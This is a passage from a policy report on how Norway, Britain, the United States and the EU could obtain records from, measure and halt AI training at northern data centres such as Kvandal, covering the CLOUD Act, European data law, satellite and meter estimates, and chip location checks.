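Under the central rule, a provider must preserve or disclose communications and customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States (FindLaw's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*). The rule covers companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public, which should include companies that rent out GPUs.

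Investigators generally need a judge's warrant to read stored emails, but they can get many customer records with a subpoena or a court order that is easier to obtain. They could therefore find out who rented chips at Kvandal more easily than they could read that customer's files.

The Act has several limits that matter for AI oversight:

- It helps investigators with a particular case. A regulator can't use it to demand monthly reports on everyone's training runs.
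- It covers records that exist, so a company doesn't have to produce logs it never kept.
- It doesn't require a provider to be able to decrypt its customers' data.
- It doesn't let American agents enter a foreign building or order the chips inside to stop.

The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Publication of White Paper on the CLOUD Act* plays down the law's importance. It says that the Act restored the practice from before the appeals court's decision, and that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires every member to have the same power over providers on its territory. The department is defending its own powers, but it is right about the convention, which Norway, Iceland, Finland, Sweden and Canada have joined. A Norwegian court could order a company in Norway to produce data it controls in Virginia. In practice, however, the arrangement favours the United States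 because the largest cloud companies outside China are American.

A provider can ask a US court to cancel or change an order that would make it break foreign law. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026), the court weighs both governments' interests, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence, and whether investigators could get it in a less harmful way. The provider can use this route only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and the other country has a data-access agreement with the United States. Britain has one, but Norway doesn't seem to. The provider could still raise Norwegian law under the older principle of comity, by which courts respect other countries' laws, but an American judge would decide how much weight to give it.

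### European limits on foreign orders

The GDPR, which also applies in Norway and Iceland, restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe. Under Article 48, a foreign court order isn't enforceable unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company that receives such an order can still send the data if it has another legal ground for the transfer. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

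But the GDPR protects only information about people. A record that an AI company used 20,000 chips for three months isn't personal data, though the name of the engineer who booked them is. So the GDPR does little to protect the records that an AI overseer would want most.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take steps to stop foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if access would conflict with EU or national law. If no treaty covers the request, a provider facing such a conflict can comply only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, including that the order gives specific reasons and that a court can review the provider's objection. A US warrant might well meet these conditions. The rule can extend to Norway and Iceland only through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement.

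Neither law helps much if the records are already in the United States. A US AI developer probably keeps its training logs at its headquarters, where its engineers use them. The US government can then demand them from the developer without asking anyone for data held in Norway.

### Quebec and Canada

Quebec has an unusually direct law on such conflicts. Its Business Concerns Records Act, which dates from the 1950s, forbids anyone to send a Quebec business's documents out of the province because a foreign authority demanded them. The Act covers more than personal information, so it could apply to a data centre's usage records. However, it lets a branch send documents to its head office in the ordinary course of business. If an American cloud company's Quebec site reports its chip use to its Seattle head office every day, those records will already be outside the province when an investigator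 asks for them.

Since 2023, Quebec's privacy law has also required companies to assess the privacy risks, including the legal protections at the destination, before sending personal information outside the province. At the federal level, the Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act lets Canada's attorney general forbid a company to give records to a foreign court if doing so would harm Canadian interests. The attorney general has to decide to use this power in each case.

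American courts can order a company to hand over evidence even when a foreign law forbids it, as the Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987), a case involving a French law. The company then has to choose which law to break, and it can face penalties in both countries.

### Can American companies refuse?

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's agreement. According to Kunert, Carniaux replied, "I cannot guarantee that, but, again, it has never happened before." According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the question concerned data from schools, town halls and other public bodies.

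This testimony shows that Microsoft would have to obey a valid order, which was already clear from the law. It doesn't show that such orders are common, though people have cited it as proof that European data in American clouds is unsafe. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* notes that Microsoft also promises to challenge American demands for European data. Microsoft fought the Irish warrant for years, so the promise has some value, but a company can lose in court. A more recent guide graded seven of the largest cloud companies on how much control they give customers, and *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reports that none had a solution to the CLOUD Act.

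A more recent case provides stronger evidence about orders to stop. On 12 June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company said it disagreed with the order but was complying (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

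The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The location of the servers made no difference, which is worrying for a host country. A Norwegian hospital that used Fable 5 would have lost access even if the model had been running in Narvik.

Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the episode proved that the United States had "a real 'kill-switch'". In a July cable, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to argue that there was no "magic button" and that pausing "narrow uses" of a technology didn't amount to a kill switch, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*. His argument isn't very convincing, because the June order covered every foreigner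 and every use. But the order shows only what Washington can do to an American company selling access to a model, not whether it could make a British operator shut down a cluster.

The dispute over records also continues. On 23 November Rubio told diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign governments by 19 December, and wrote that it "should not be conflated with China's data access rules". The two do differ, since American investigators normally need a judge's approval to read stored messages. But European concerns also extend to American intelligence surveillance, which is conducted under different powers from criminal warrants. That surveillance was the main reason the EU's highest court struck down a data-transfer deal in its 2020 *Schrems II* ruling.

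### Sovereign clouds and the draft EU law

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to prevent foreign governments from accessing the data or interrupting the service. In one type, an American company owns the service but gives it separate European management, staff and data centres, as Amazon has done in Germany. In the other, a European company runs the service using American technology. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence firm Thales, does this with Google's software.

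The second type offers better legal protection because an order to Google doesn't automatically bind Thales. France's SecNumCloud certificate requires legal and technical safeguards against demands from outside the EU. But the European company relies on its American partner for updates, so the US government might be able to make the service worse over time even if it couldn't read the data.

Some services also let customers hold their own encryption keys, so that the provider can hand over only unreadable files. This works well for storage but is harder for AI training. Chips have to decrypt the data to calculate with it, and keeping it secret from the provider at that stage takes special hardware. Even with encryption, the provider would know how many chips the customer used, because it bills for them.

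In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would sort cloud services into four levels. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) summarises them roughly as follows:

1. The provider stores and processes data in the EU.
2. It also shows that it is independent of non-EU countries and says where its software comes from.
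3. It is under EU ownership and control, though the Commission can accept providers from some other countries.
4. It has full control over its software supply chain, with no interference from any non-EU country.

At level 4, no outside company may have effective control over how the software develops, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). A cluster like Kvandal might fail to meet that requirement whoever owned it, because Nvidia's chips depend heavily on Nvidia's software. Nscale would also have trouble at level 3 unless the Commission accepted British providers.

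This matters less for frontier training than it may seem. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* points out that a provider doesn't need any of these levels to operate in the EU. They affect what public bodies can buy. ICLE, an American think tank that opposes the plan, reports that the Commission expects only about 10% of public-sector uses to need the top levels, but it worries that the requirements will spread into private markets. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the law would probably preserve the status quo.

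The Council of the EU hopes to adopt the law in late 2027, but LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) suggests that the advantage it gives European companies may be removed before then. The draft is marked as relevant to the EEA, so Norway and Iceland may eventually adopt it too.

Sovereign clouds would reduce American control over some northern data centres. But they wouldn't create any new oversight of AI, because a European operator outside US jurisdiction doesn't have to tell the Norwegian government or the EU what its customers are training.

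### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. They must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to pose systemic risk, so their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

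The European Commission can ask for documents, examine a model, and restrict or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Norway's powers over an American developer are weaker.

But these rules depend on the developer wanting European customers. If a company trained a model at Kvandal and kept it for its own research, it would probably have no duties under them. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, though a developer that plans to release a very large model may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission can take a model off the market, but that power doesn't allow it to turn off chips in Narvik.

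The Act won't apply in Norway and Iceland until a joint committee of the EU and the EEA countries adds it to the EEA Agreement and the two countries put it into national law. This hadn't happened by late 2025. At that time, Norway was aiming to have its own version in force by late summer 2026. It isn't clear that it met that date, and the EU's plan to amend the Act gave Norway a reason to wait. The Act may therefore not yet bind a company in Narvik or Reykjavik.

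This delay makes little difference to the largest developers. They sell to the EU's 450 million people, so the Act covers their models wherever they train them. The delay matters more for a model offered only in Norway or Iceland. Once the Act applies there, offering a model in Oslo should bring it under the Act just as offering it in Berlin does, though training one in Narvik still won't by itself.

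### A training run in northern Norway

Suppose an American developer rents chips directly from a British operator in northern Norway and starts a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. With the capacity projected for Kvandal, the run would take about a week. On the second day, the Norwegian government hears that the model may be able to attack power grids.

Norway can demand information from the companies on its soil. The operator could say who the customer is and how many chips it is using, but the training code and test results are probably in California. Britain could try to get the operator's records through its own courts or security laws. The United States can go to the developer, which has all of this information, but it would need an investigation or some other legal basis because federal rules no longer require developers to report large training runs.

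Norway's Security Act lets the cabinet block an activity that poses more than an insignificant risk to national security. In 2021 the government used it to stop the sale of Bergen Engines, a Norwegian engine maker, to a Russian-controlled company. An attack tool for power grids would be a good reason to use it again, even without a data-centre licence. The United States could probably use export controls to stop the work, since the developer has to send code and a partly trained model abroad. The June order is a precedent, but it dealt with access to finished models. Britain has no obvious law for stopping the work and might have to persuade the operator to stop.

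Only Norway can send police to the building or have the grid company disconnect it. But the operator could cut off the customer remotely, and the developer could end the run from its own offices, so Britain and the United States would not need to send anyone if the companies obeyed their orders.

The United States has the most power to punish the developer. Deliberately breaking US export controls can lead to 20 years in prison, and the company's managers, money and other data centres are mostly in America. Britain could punish the operator if it broke British law. Norway could fine the operator or keep the power off, but that would mainly hurt a British company for something its American customer did. If the developer has no staff or property in Norway, it may lose little more than a week's rent.

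If Norway wants to stop the run and the United States wants it finished, Norway can stop it by cutting the power. If the United States wants to stop it and Norway doesn't, the developer will almost certainly obey the US government. Norway can't keep the run going, because it has neither the code nor the engineers.

An American order to stop training would be much harder to get around than a Norwegian power cut, because it would bind the developer in Texas as well as in Norway. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if Norway cut the power halfway through, the developer could load the latest copy onto another cluster and continue. At a site the size of Stargate Abilene in Texas, the second half of the training would take about 20 hours.

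Anthropic shut its models down on the day it received the order, whereas a request for evidence between governments usually takes months. By then, the developer could have trained the model, copied it to other countries and released it. Norway would therefore need its legal powers and technical contacts ready before the training run began.

### What each government can do alone

| Task | Norway | Britain | United States | EU |
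|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the site exists | Yes | Yes, through the operator | Yes, through the developer | Not through the AI Act |
| Knowing its size | Yes for power, and for chips if it changes its rules | Yes, if it can require the operator to report | Partly: the chips the developer rents | No |
| Knowing what it computes | No, beyond the customer and amount of use | No, for the same reason | Yes, if it has legal grounds to ask the developer | Partly, if the developer will sell the model in the EU |
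| Being able to stop it | Yes, at this site | Probably only with the operator's help | Yes, if the developer obeys | No, but it can keep the model off its market |

This table assumes an American developer. If the developer were French, most of the entries in the American column would apply to France instead. If Microsoft rented the computing capacity and supplied it to an American developer, the United States would have two companies to ask. In Inner Mongolia, where a Chinese company runs the site for Chinese customers, China can do all four tasks alone, and no other government can legally demand records or stop the computing.

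## What satellites, meters and chips reveal about a northern site

Foreign governments and independent researchers often have to rely on satellite pictures to find a data centre and estimate its size. The host country also has electricity meters, permits and sometimes records of the heat a data centre supplies to its neighbours. Newer chips can also help show which country they are in.

Satellite estimates are less reliable for a northern site because it may need fewer cooling units or use seawater instead, and because there is little daylight in winter. But an electricity meter is slightly more useful there, since less of the power goes to cooling. A site like Kvandal is therefore harder for outsiders to measure, but probably easier for Norway.

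### From cooling equipment to compute

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's size in six steps:

1. Researchers learn of a site from news stories, company announcements or social media. If they know only the county, they search satellite pictures for cleared land and large new buildings.
2. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation.
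3. They identify the type of cooling, then count the units and measure the fans.
4. A statistical model, which Epoch AI built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
5. They multiply that capacity by the number of units and divide by an overhead to get IT power. The overhead is there because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.
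6. Unless they already know the chips, they infer the type from who owns them and when the building opened, then convert megawatts to H100e.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well this can work. On one building, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, and by industry convention every 3 gallons a minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of cooling:

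144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. The overhead should be between 1 and the building's peak PUE, which Epoch AI assumes is 1.2 for Google. That gives an IT power of 175 to 210 MW.

Other estimates have been less precise. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those figures, so the model may be less accurate for new sites. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Kvandal's projected 92 MW means between 66 and 129 MW.

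The biggest mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some sites also mix types of cooling equipment. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centres' effect on public water supplies, mentions a large data centre that uses dry coolers for its AI servers and evaporation to help cool the others.

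Satellite pictures are better for checking whether a company has built what it announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's press releases. On 21 April 2025 the developer reported that the steel structures were complete. A picture from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Pictures of Kvandal could similarly show whether Nscale is keeping to its schedule, without relying on Nscale's own reports.

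### How a cool climate affects the count

A dry cooler works better in colder air. To choose one, an engineer needs to know how much hotter the fluid entering the cooler is than the outdoor air, according to a selection guide from the manufacturer Liebert. For the outdoor air, the engineer uses a design temperature that is usually close to the hottest the site will get.

As a first approximation, the heat a dry cooler removes is proportional to that difference. Suppose the coolant enters at 45°C:

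- In air at 35°C, the difference is 10°C.
- In air at 25°C, the difference is 20°C.

The same cooler therefore removes about twice as much heat in the colder air. This illustration leaves out fan speed, coolant flow and air density, but it suggests that a developer who plans for 25°C summer days might need only half as many coolers as one who plans for 35°C. An analyst who used the hot-climate figure for both sites would then estimate the northern site's power at half its true value.

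That error would be larger than Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4. Epoch AI says product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two, depending on operating conditions, but that it hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its published range combines all its test cases, so it doesn't show whether the model is less accurate in cold places.

Whether the problem occurs depends on what cooling equipment developers buy. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) lists local climate among the main influences on cooling design, along with space, cost and the amount of heat. But a company that uses one standard design everywhere would install as many coolers in Narvik as in Texas and run the fans in Narvik more slowly. Counting coolers would then give roughly the right size for the site, though spare units could even make it look bigger than it is.

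Warmer coolant also makes the climate matter less. If Nvidia's Rubin chips take in water at 45°C and return it at, say, 55°C, the temperature difference between water and air becomes 20°C in the hotter air and 30°C in the cooler air. The northern cooler then removes only 1.5 times as much heat as the one in hotter air. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modelled the weather in 57 cities and found that dry coolers could supply water at 45°C for at least 99.5% of the year across 77% of the world's land. As more companies use warm water, sites in hot countries may look more like northern ones.

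Cooling towers need a different calculation because they evaporate water. Their performance depends mainly on the wet-bulb temperature, according to ASHRAE's engineering handbook chapter *Cooling Towers*. The wet-bulb temperature is roughly the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach in the surrounding air, and it is lower when the air is dry.

A cooling tower's standard rating assumes a fairly warm wet-bulb temperature of 25.6°C and water that cools from 35 to 29.4°C, according to documentation from Big Ladder Software. Water flowing at three gallons a minute releases about 4.4 kilowatts when it cools by that much, and the Omaha example uses this conversion. So the close match at Omaha shows that Epoch AI's model can predict a tower's standard rating. It doesn't show how much more heat the tower could remove in colder air.

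### Seawater and underground halls

Google's campus at Hamina, a former paper mill, draws seawater for cooling from the Gulf of Finland through a tunnel built for the mill. Pumps and heat exchangers, which can sit inside an ordinary building, do much of the cooling that rows of fans do elsewhere. The site therefore has fewer fans for a method that relies on counting them.

Nscale's planned seawater plant could cause the same problem near Narvik. But the cooling system visible on Kvandal's first building in July suggests the site has outdoor equipment too. Counting only the outdoor units would give too low a figure if they share the cooling with the seawater plant, but the count could be about right if they are just a backup.

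The problem also occurs outside the north. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power.

A few Nordic data centres are underground. Green Mountain runs one in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger, and the Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies an old mine further north. Both are cooled with fjord water. In Helsinki, a small data centre opened in a wartime bomb shelter beneath the Uspenski Cathedral and supplied heat to the city's homes. Satellite pictures show very little about the size of a hall inside a mountain, but the operators advertised these sites, which also needed ordinary grid connections. The large AI sites at Øvrebø and Kvandal are above ground.

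### Darkness, cloud and snow

Most commercial satellite pictures record reflected sunlight, so clouds and darkness spoil them. Narvik is at 68° north, where the sun stays below the horizon from about the end of November to mid-January. From early November to around 10 February, it never rises much more than 7° above the horizon. At that angle, a building 15 metres high casts a shadow about 120 metres long, which can hide a lot of equipment.

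Epoch AI's latest picture of the Kvandal site is from July, and nobody is likely to get a clear daylight picture of the finished cooling equipment before February. An inspector could check the equipment on site in an afternoon.

Winter darkness depends on latitude, so it affects some cold sites more than others. At Øvrebø, in southern Norway, the midday sun still reaches about 8° above the horizon in late December. At Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which is about as far north as Madrid, it reaches about 26°. Analysts can therefore keep watching Inner Mongolia all winter, though it is much colder there than on the Norwegian coast.

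Snow can cover cleared ground and small equipment, which makes construction harder to follow. But cold weather can make it easier to see whether a site is running. Moist air from a cooling tower condenses into a visible cloud, and warm exhaust may melt the snow near the fans. Dry coolers don't evaporate water, so they don't produce that cloud.

Thermal cameras could help in winter because they detect heat instead of sunlight. The HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests using such images to look for heat from data halls, chillers and substations. Warm equipment should stand out clearly against frozen ground, but clouds can still block the view, and the Norwegian coast is often cloudy. Radar satellites work through cloud and darkness, but they are better at showing a building's shape than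 whether its computers are on.

### What the host country can measure

Besides its register and grid queue, Norway has electricity meters that show how much power a site uses, so it doesn't need to count fans. Grid companies send the readings to Elhub, a central database that belongs to Statnett. Finland has a similar system. Readings for individual customers aren't public, so a foreign researcher can't look up Kvandal's, and another government would need Norway or the company to share them.

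If a site's meter records 72 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month, the site draws an average of 100 MW, and its IT power is that figure divided by the PUE. Zhang and colleagues estimate a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08 for the best current liquid-cooled sites when they need no chillers. Ko, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, simulated a mid-sized data centre and got 1.25 with warm-water cooling and 1.43 with air cooling.

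| Assumed cooling | PUE | IT power if the meter averages 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Best liquid cooling, no chillers | 1.07 | 93 MW |
| Warm-water cooling, simulated site | 1.25 | 80 MW |
| Air cooling, simulated site | 1.43 | 70 MW |

Even an analyst who knew nothing about the cooling would get a narrower range than Epoch AI gets from satellite pictures. In a cold climate, the answer should be near the top of the table. Cooling also varies less over the year there, so a sudden rise in power use in July would probably come from more computing, while in Texas it might come from hot weather.

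Sites rarely draw their full capacity, so the highest hourly meter reading is a better guide to a site's size than the monthly average, though a half-empty site would still look smaller than it is.

Permits can reveal a planned site before it uses any power. In the EU and the European Economic Area, plants that can burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more generally need an industrial emissions permit. Diesel generators turn roughly 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so a data centre with about 20 MW of backup power could reach that threshold. Epoch AI uses similar American permits to estimate peak power, since companies often install enough generators to run the whole site. It warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have too little backup power to do this.

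Permits and pictures of a site are more useful when compared. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but pictures taken from a plane in 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company started removing the extra ones. A northern government could check generators or cooling units the same way.

A seawater plant also leaves records, because the operator normally needs permission to take in and return the water. One cubic metre of seawater a second, warmed by 10°C, carries away about 41 MW, so a site that produced 100 MW of heat would need about 2.4 cubic metres a second. Seawater cooling makes Kvandal harder to measure from space, but Norway could get a good estimate of its heat output from the flow and the temperatures.

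District heating gives a rougher figure. The data centre that Nebius runs at Mäntsälä, in Finland, has supplied heat to the town for years, and Google has arranged to do the same in Hamina. If a heating company received 100 gigawatt-hours from a data centre in a year, after subtracting the heat added by heat pumps, the site must have used at least 11.4 MW on average. Homes need little heating in summer, and a small town can't use all the heat from a large cluster, so at a 75 MW site like Mäntsälä, the heat delivered could account for only a small part of the computing.

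### Horinger as a test

Data centres in Inner Mongolia are harder to assess because foreign analysts can't expect access to Chinese meter readings. For Horinger, Epoch AI had to combine satellite images with company statements and assumptions about the chips.

Satellite pictures can show whether a building is running as well as whether it is finished. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks. Epoch AI saw these streaks over Horinger's first building in June 2025, and what looked like condensed vapour in March 2026. In May 2026 it took cars parked outside another building as a sign that people were working there.

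The dates are still approximate. Building 5 was almost complete on 12 May 2026 and running by 18 August, so it could have started at any time in between. Over that summer, Epoch AI's figure for the site's IT power almost doubled, from 87 to 170 MW. A treaty requiring countries to report new capacity within a month would need faster checks.

Epoch AI used Chinese public documents to fill some gaps. A local government announced that Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September, and Epoch AI allowed another three months for installing servers. For Building 6, it multiplied a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. Neither figure would be visible in satellite images, and an error in either would make the forecast wrong.

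Horinger provides little evidence about whether cold causes errors. China Daily quotes a local data-centre manager who puts the average annual temperature there at 7°C, but engineers size cooling equipment for the summer, which is fairly hot. The site also uses cooling towers, so the dry-cooler calculation doesn't apply.

Applying the factor of 1.4 to Horinger gives a range of about 120 to 240 MW. That range shows that the site is much smaller than Colossus 2, but it is too wide to check a limit of, say, 200 MW.

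Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus in the same region, run by the Chinese company VNET, has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e, both more than Horinger. It says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. The H100e figure assumes that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. If they were Nvidia Blackwell chips, with the same compute per megawatt as the Melbourne site mentioned earlier, the total would be about 250,000 H100e. Misidentifying the chips could therefore cause a larger error than miscounting the cooling units.

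### Using reply times to locate chips

Some advanced AI chips contain a secret digital key that can prove their identity. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply.

A signal covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. It has to travel to the chip and back, so a reply after one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 km away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the American think tank IAPS, explains that the method gives only this maximum. Data rarely takes a straight route, and equipment along the way adds delays.

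IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo that replies to a server in Osaka. The one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 933 km of the server (the actual distance is about 400 km) and can't plausibly be in China. If the chip were in Shanghai, the time would be 24.24 milliseconds and the limit 4,848 km. A circle of that radius includes both China and Japan, so a slow reply proves very little about where a chip is.

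The table applies this to northern sites. It assumes that the landmark server is right next to the data centre, and the distances are approximate.

| Where the chip should be | Country to rule out | Distance | Longest reply time that rules it out | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kvandal | China | 4,200 km | 42 milliseconds | Yes |
| Kvandal | Russia | 450 km | 4.5 milliseconds | Probably, with a server nearby |
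| Kvandal | Sweden | Under 30 km | 0.3 milliseconds | Not reliably |
| Lappeenranta, Finland | Russia | Under 30 km | 0.3 milliseconds | Not reliably |
| Keflavik, Iceland | Britain | Over 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds | Yes |
| Montreal, Quebec | United States | 60 km | 0.6 milliseconds | Not reliably |

A server in Oslo wouldn't be much use for locating chips at Kvandal. Kvandal is about 1,000 km away, so a reply would take 10 milliseconds even with no added delay. That would only place the chip within about 1,000 km of Oslo, an area that includes all of Denmark, most of Sweden and some of Russia.

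The method suits Norway and Iceland well for the United States, which mainly wants to keep chips out of China. Confusing Norway with Sweden would rarely matter to US officials, though it would matter to a Norwegian regulator who wanted to know whether chips had left the country. Lappeenranta, near Finland's border with Russia, is the most difficult case, because Nebius plans a 310 MW site there and US export rules also restrict chips for Russia. IAPS cites a similar pair, Gdańsk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, which are about 100 km apart, as too close together for the method to separate reliably if someone is trying to defeat it.

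Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest another check that would help near borders. Officials would pick chips at random and ask the owner to send them to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that this would be little burden, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year. At that rate, Kvandal would replace around 135 of its 30,000 Rubin chips each year.

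Satellite navigation signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Timing chips' replies is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The method works only once the chips are installed and connected to a network, so it can't track them on the way to Norway.

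Nvidia has built a version of this. It measures the delay to Nvidia's own servers and locates a chip about as well as other internet services can, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a certified third party run the servers instead, to avoid conflicts of interest. It presents reply times combined with physical inspections as the best option, but argues that people have paid too little attention to their "significant shortcomings". In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips able to resist a powerful state's attempts to fake their location were at least two years away.

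Identifying the chips at Kvandal may prove more useful than locating them. If Nvidia knew the serial number and model of every chip that replied from there, it could give Norway a chip count and remove the largest source of error in Epoch AI's estimate. But the count would include only the chips that replied, and it wouldn't help at Horinger, where the chips are Huawei's.

### Why the use of the chips stays hidden

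None of these methods shows which model the chips are training, or whether they are training one. A picture of spinning fans shows only that something inside is producing heat. Houses in Mäntsälä get the same heat whether the chips are running a chatbot or training a model. A location check can confirm that a chip is in Norway without revealing what it is computing, which is one reason companies might accept such checks.

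Power use gives some clues. Demand for chatbots rises and falls over the day, while a big training run keeps thousands of chips busy for days or weeks. But operators can fill quiet hours with other jobs, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work by power use alone if a state wanted to mislead inspectors. They are more optimistic if inspectors can temporarily see the code, because the inspectors could then learn what each kind of work looks like. Baker and colleagues include power sensors in their six layers of checks but treat satellite pictures only as a supplement.

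Nvidia says its monitoring software lets operators follow performance, temperature and power use across all their GPUs. Like a cloud company's bills, this data could indicate a large training run but wouldn't show whether the model was dangerous.

Electricity meter readings can sometimes rule out a training run. At Kvandal's projected size, the computers would use about 15 gigawatt-hours during the 6.6 days of a run of 10²⁶ calculations. If they used only 5 gigawatt-hours in a month, nobody could have completed the run there that month at a third of peak speed. But a site in full use would consume about 66 gigawatt-hours a month, which could easily include such a run. A run of 10²⁴ calculations would use only 0.15 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.2% of that monthly total, too little for a regulator to pick out from the bill.

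## Whether stricter rules would move the clusters elsewhere

Meters and satellites can't show what a northern data centre computes, so a host government that wants to know has to require the companies to report it. The usual objection is that developers would then build in a country that requires less disclosure, so the host would lose the investment and the computing would continue without oversight.

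Stricter rules could easily push planned projects elsewhere, but they are much less likely to move data centres that are already built. When Dublin and Amsterdam restricted data centres, some developers looked elsewhere, but there is little evidence that they went north. Power limits like these are also a poor guide to how developers would react to rules on AI.

### What can move

A developer with only a grid reservation can drop a Norwegian plan quite cheaply, but leaving a finished building costs much more. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, the owner of a 100 MW site could take away about $2.6 billion of servers and networking equipment but would leave behind about $1.2 billion of other investment, mostly in the building and its power and cooling. The owner could sell the building, though, and would probably find a buyer where grid capacity is scarce.

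Kvandal's 420 or so racks weigh roughly a tonne and a half each, so a few dozen lorries could carry them. Finding another building with enough spare power and liquid cooling would be harder. If the move took three months, the equipment at a 100 MW site would lose about $130 million in value while it sat idle. American export law would still apply to the chips, so moving them to some destinations would require a licence.

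By comparison, keeping two inspectors on site around the clock would cost about $11.5 million over five years. No sensible owner would move to avoid that, but it might be worth moving to escape a ban on the site's most profitable work.

The tenant can avoid a rule without moving any chips. If Norway required reports on frontier training, Microsoft could train its models in Atlanta and use Kvandal to answer chatbot requests. Kvandal would stay in use, but Norway would learn nothing about the training.

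A country with strict rules could also lose its advanced computing gradually. Owners replace their chips every few years, and they could install the new ones in another country while the older chips kept running in the north.

### Where projects went after Dublin and Amsterdam

Ireland's regulator effectively stopped new grid connections for data centres around Dublin in 2021. According to AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland's Data Center Crisis Means for the EU's AI Sovereignty Plans*, new sites had to be in parts of the grid with spare capacity and enough local generation. The grid operator, EirGrid, began telling developers it wouldn't connect new sites in the Dublin area until at least 2028 (RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*).

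The existing data centres stayed. KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset* says Dublin had 1,150 MW in operation in the first half of 2025, just behind London, which had the most in Europe. But it also says development had stalled.

The Journal (2024) reported that some operators were choosing Aragon, in north-eastern Spain, for new projects. Officials there offered faster permits, and both Amazon and Microsoft planned to invest. Amazon's Spanish plans have since grown to €33.7 billion, its largest investment in the EU (Whelan, in *High electricity costs threaten Ireland's data centre and AI expansion*). Other operators looked at County Offaly, in the Irish Midlands, according to Outlook Business's *Ireland Embraced AI Boom*.

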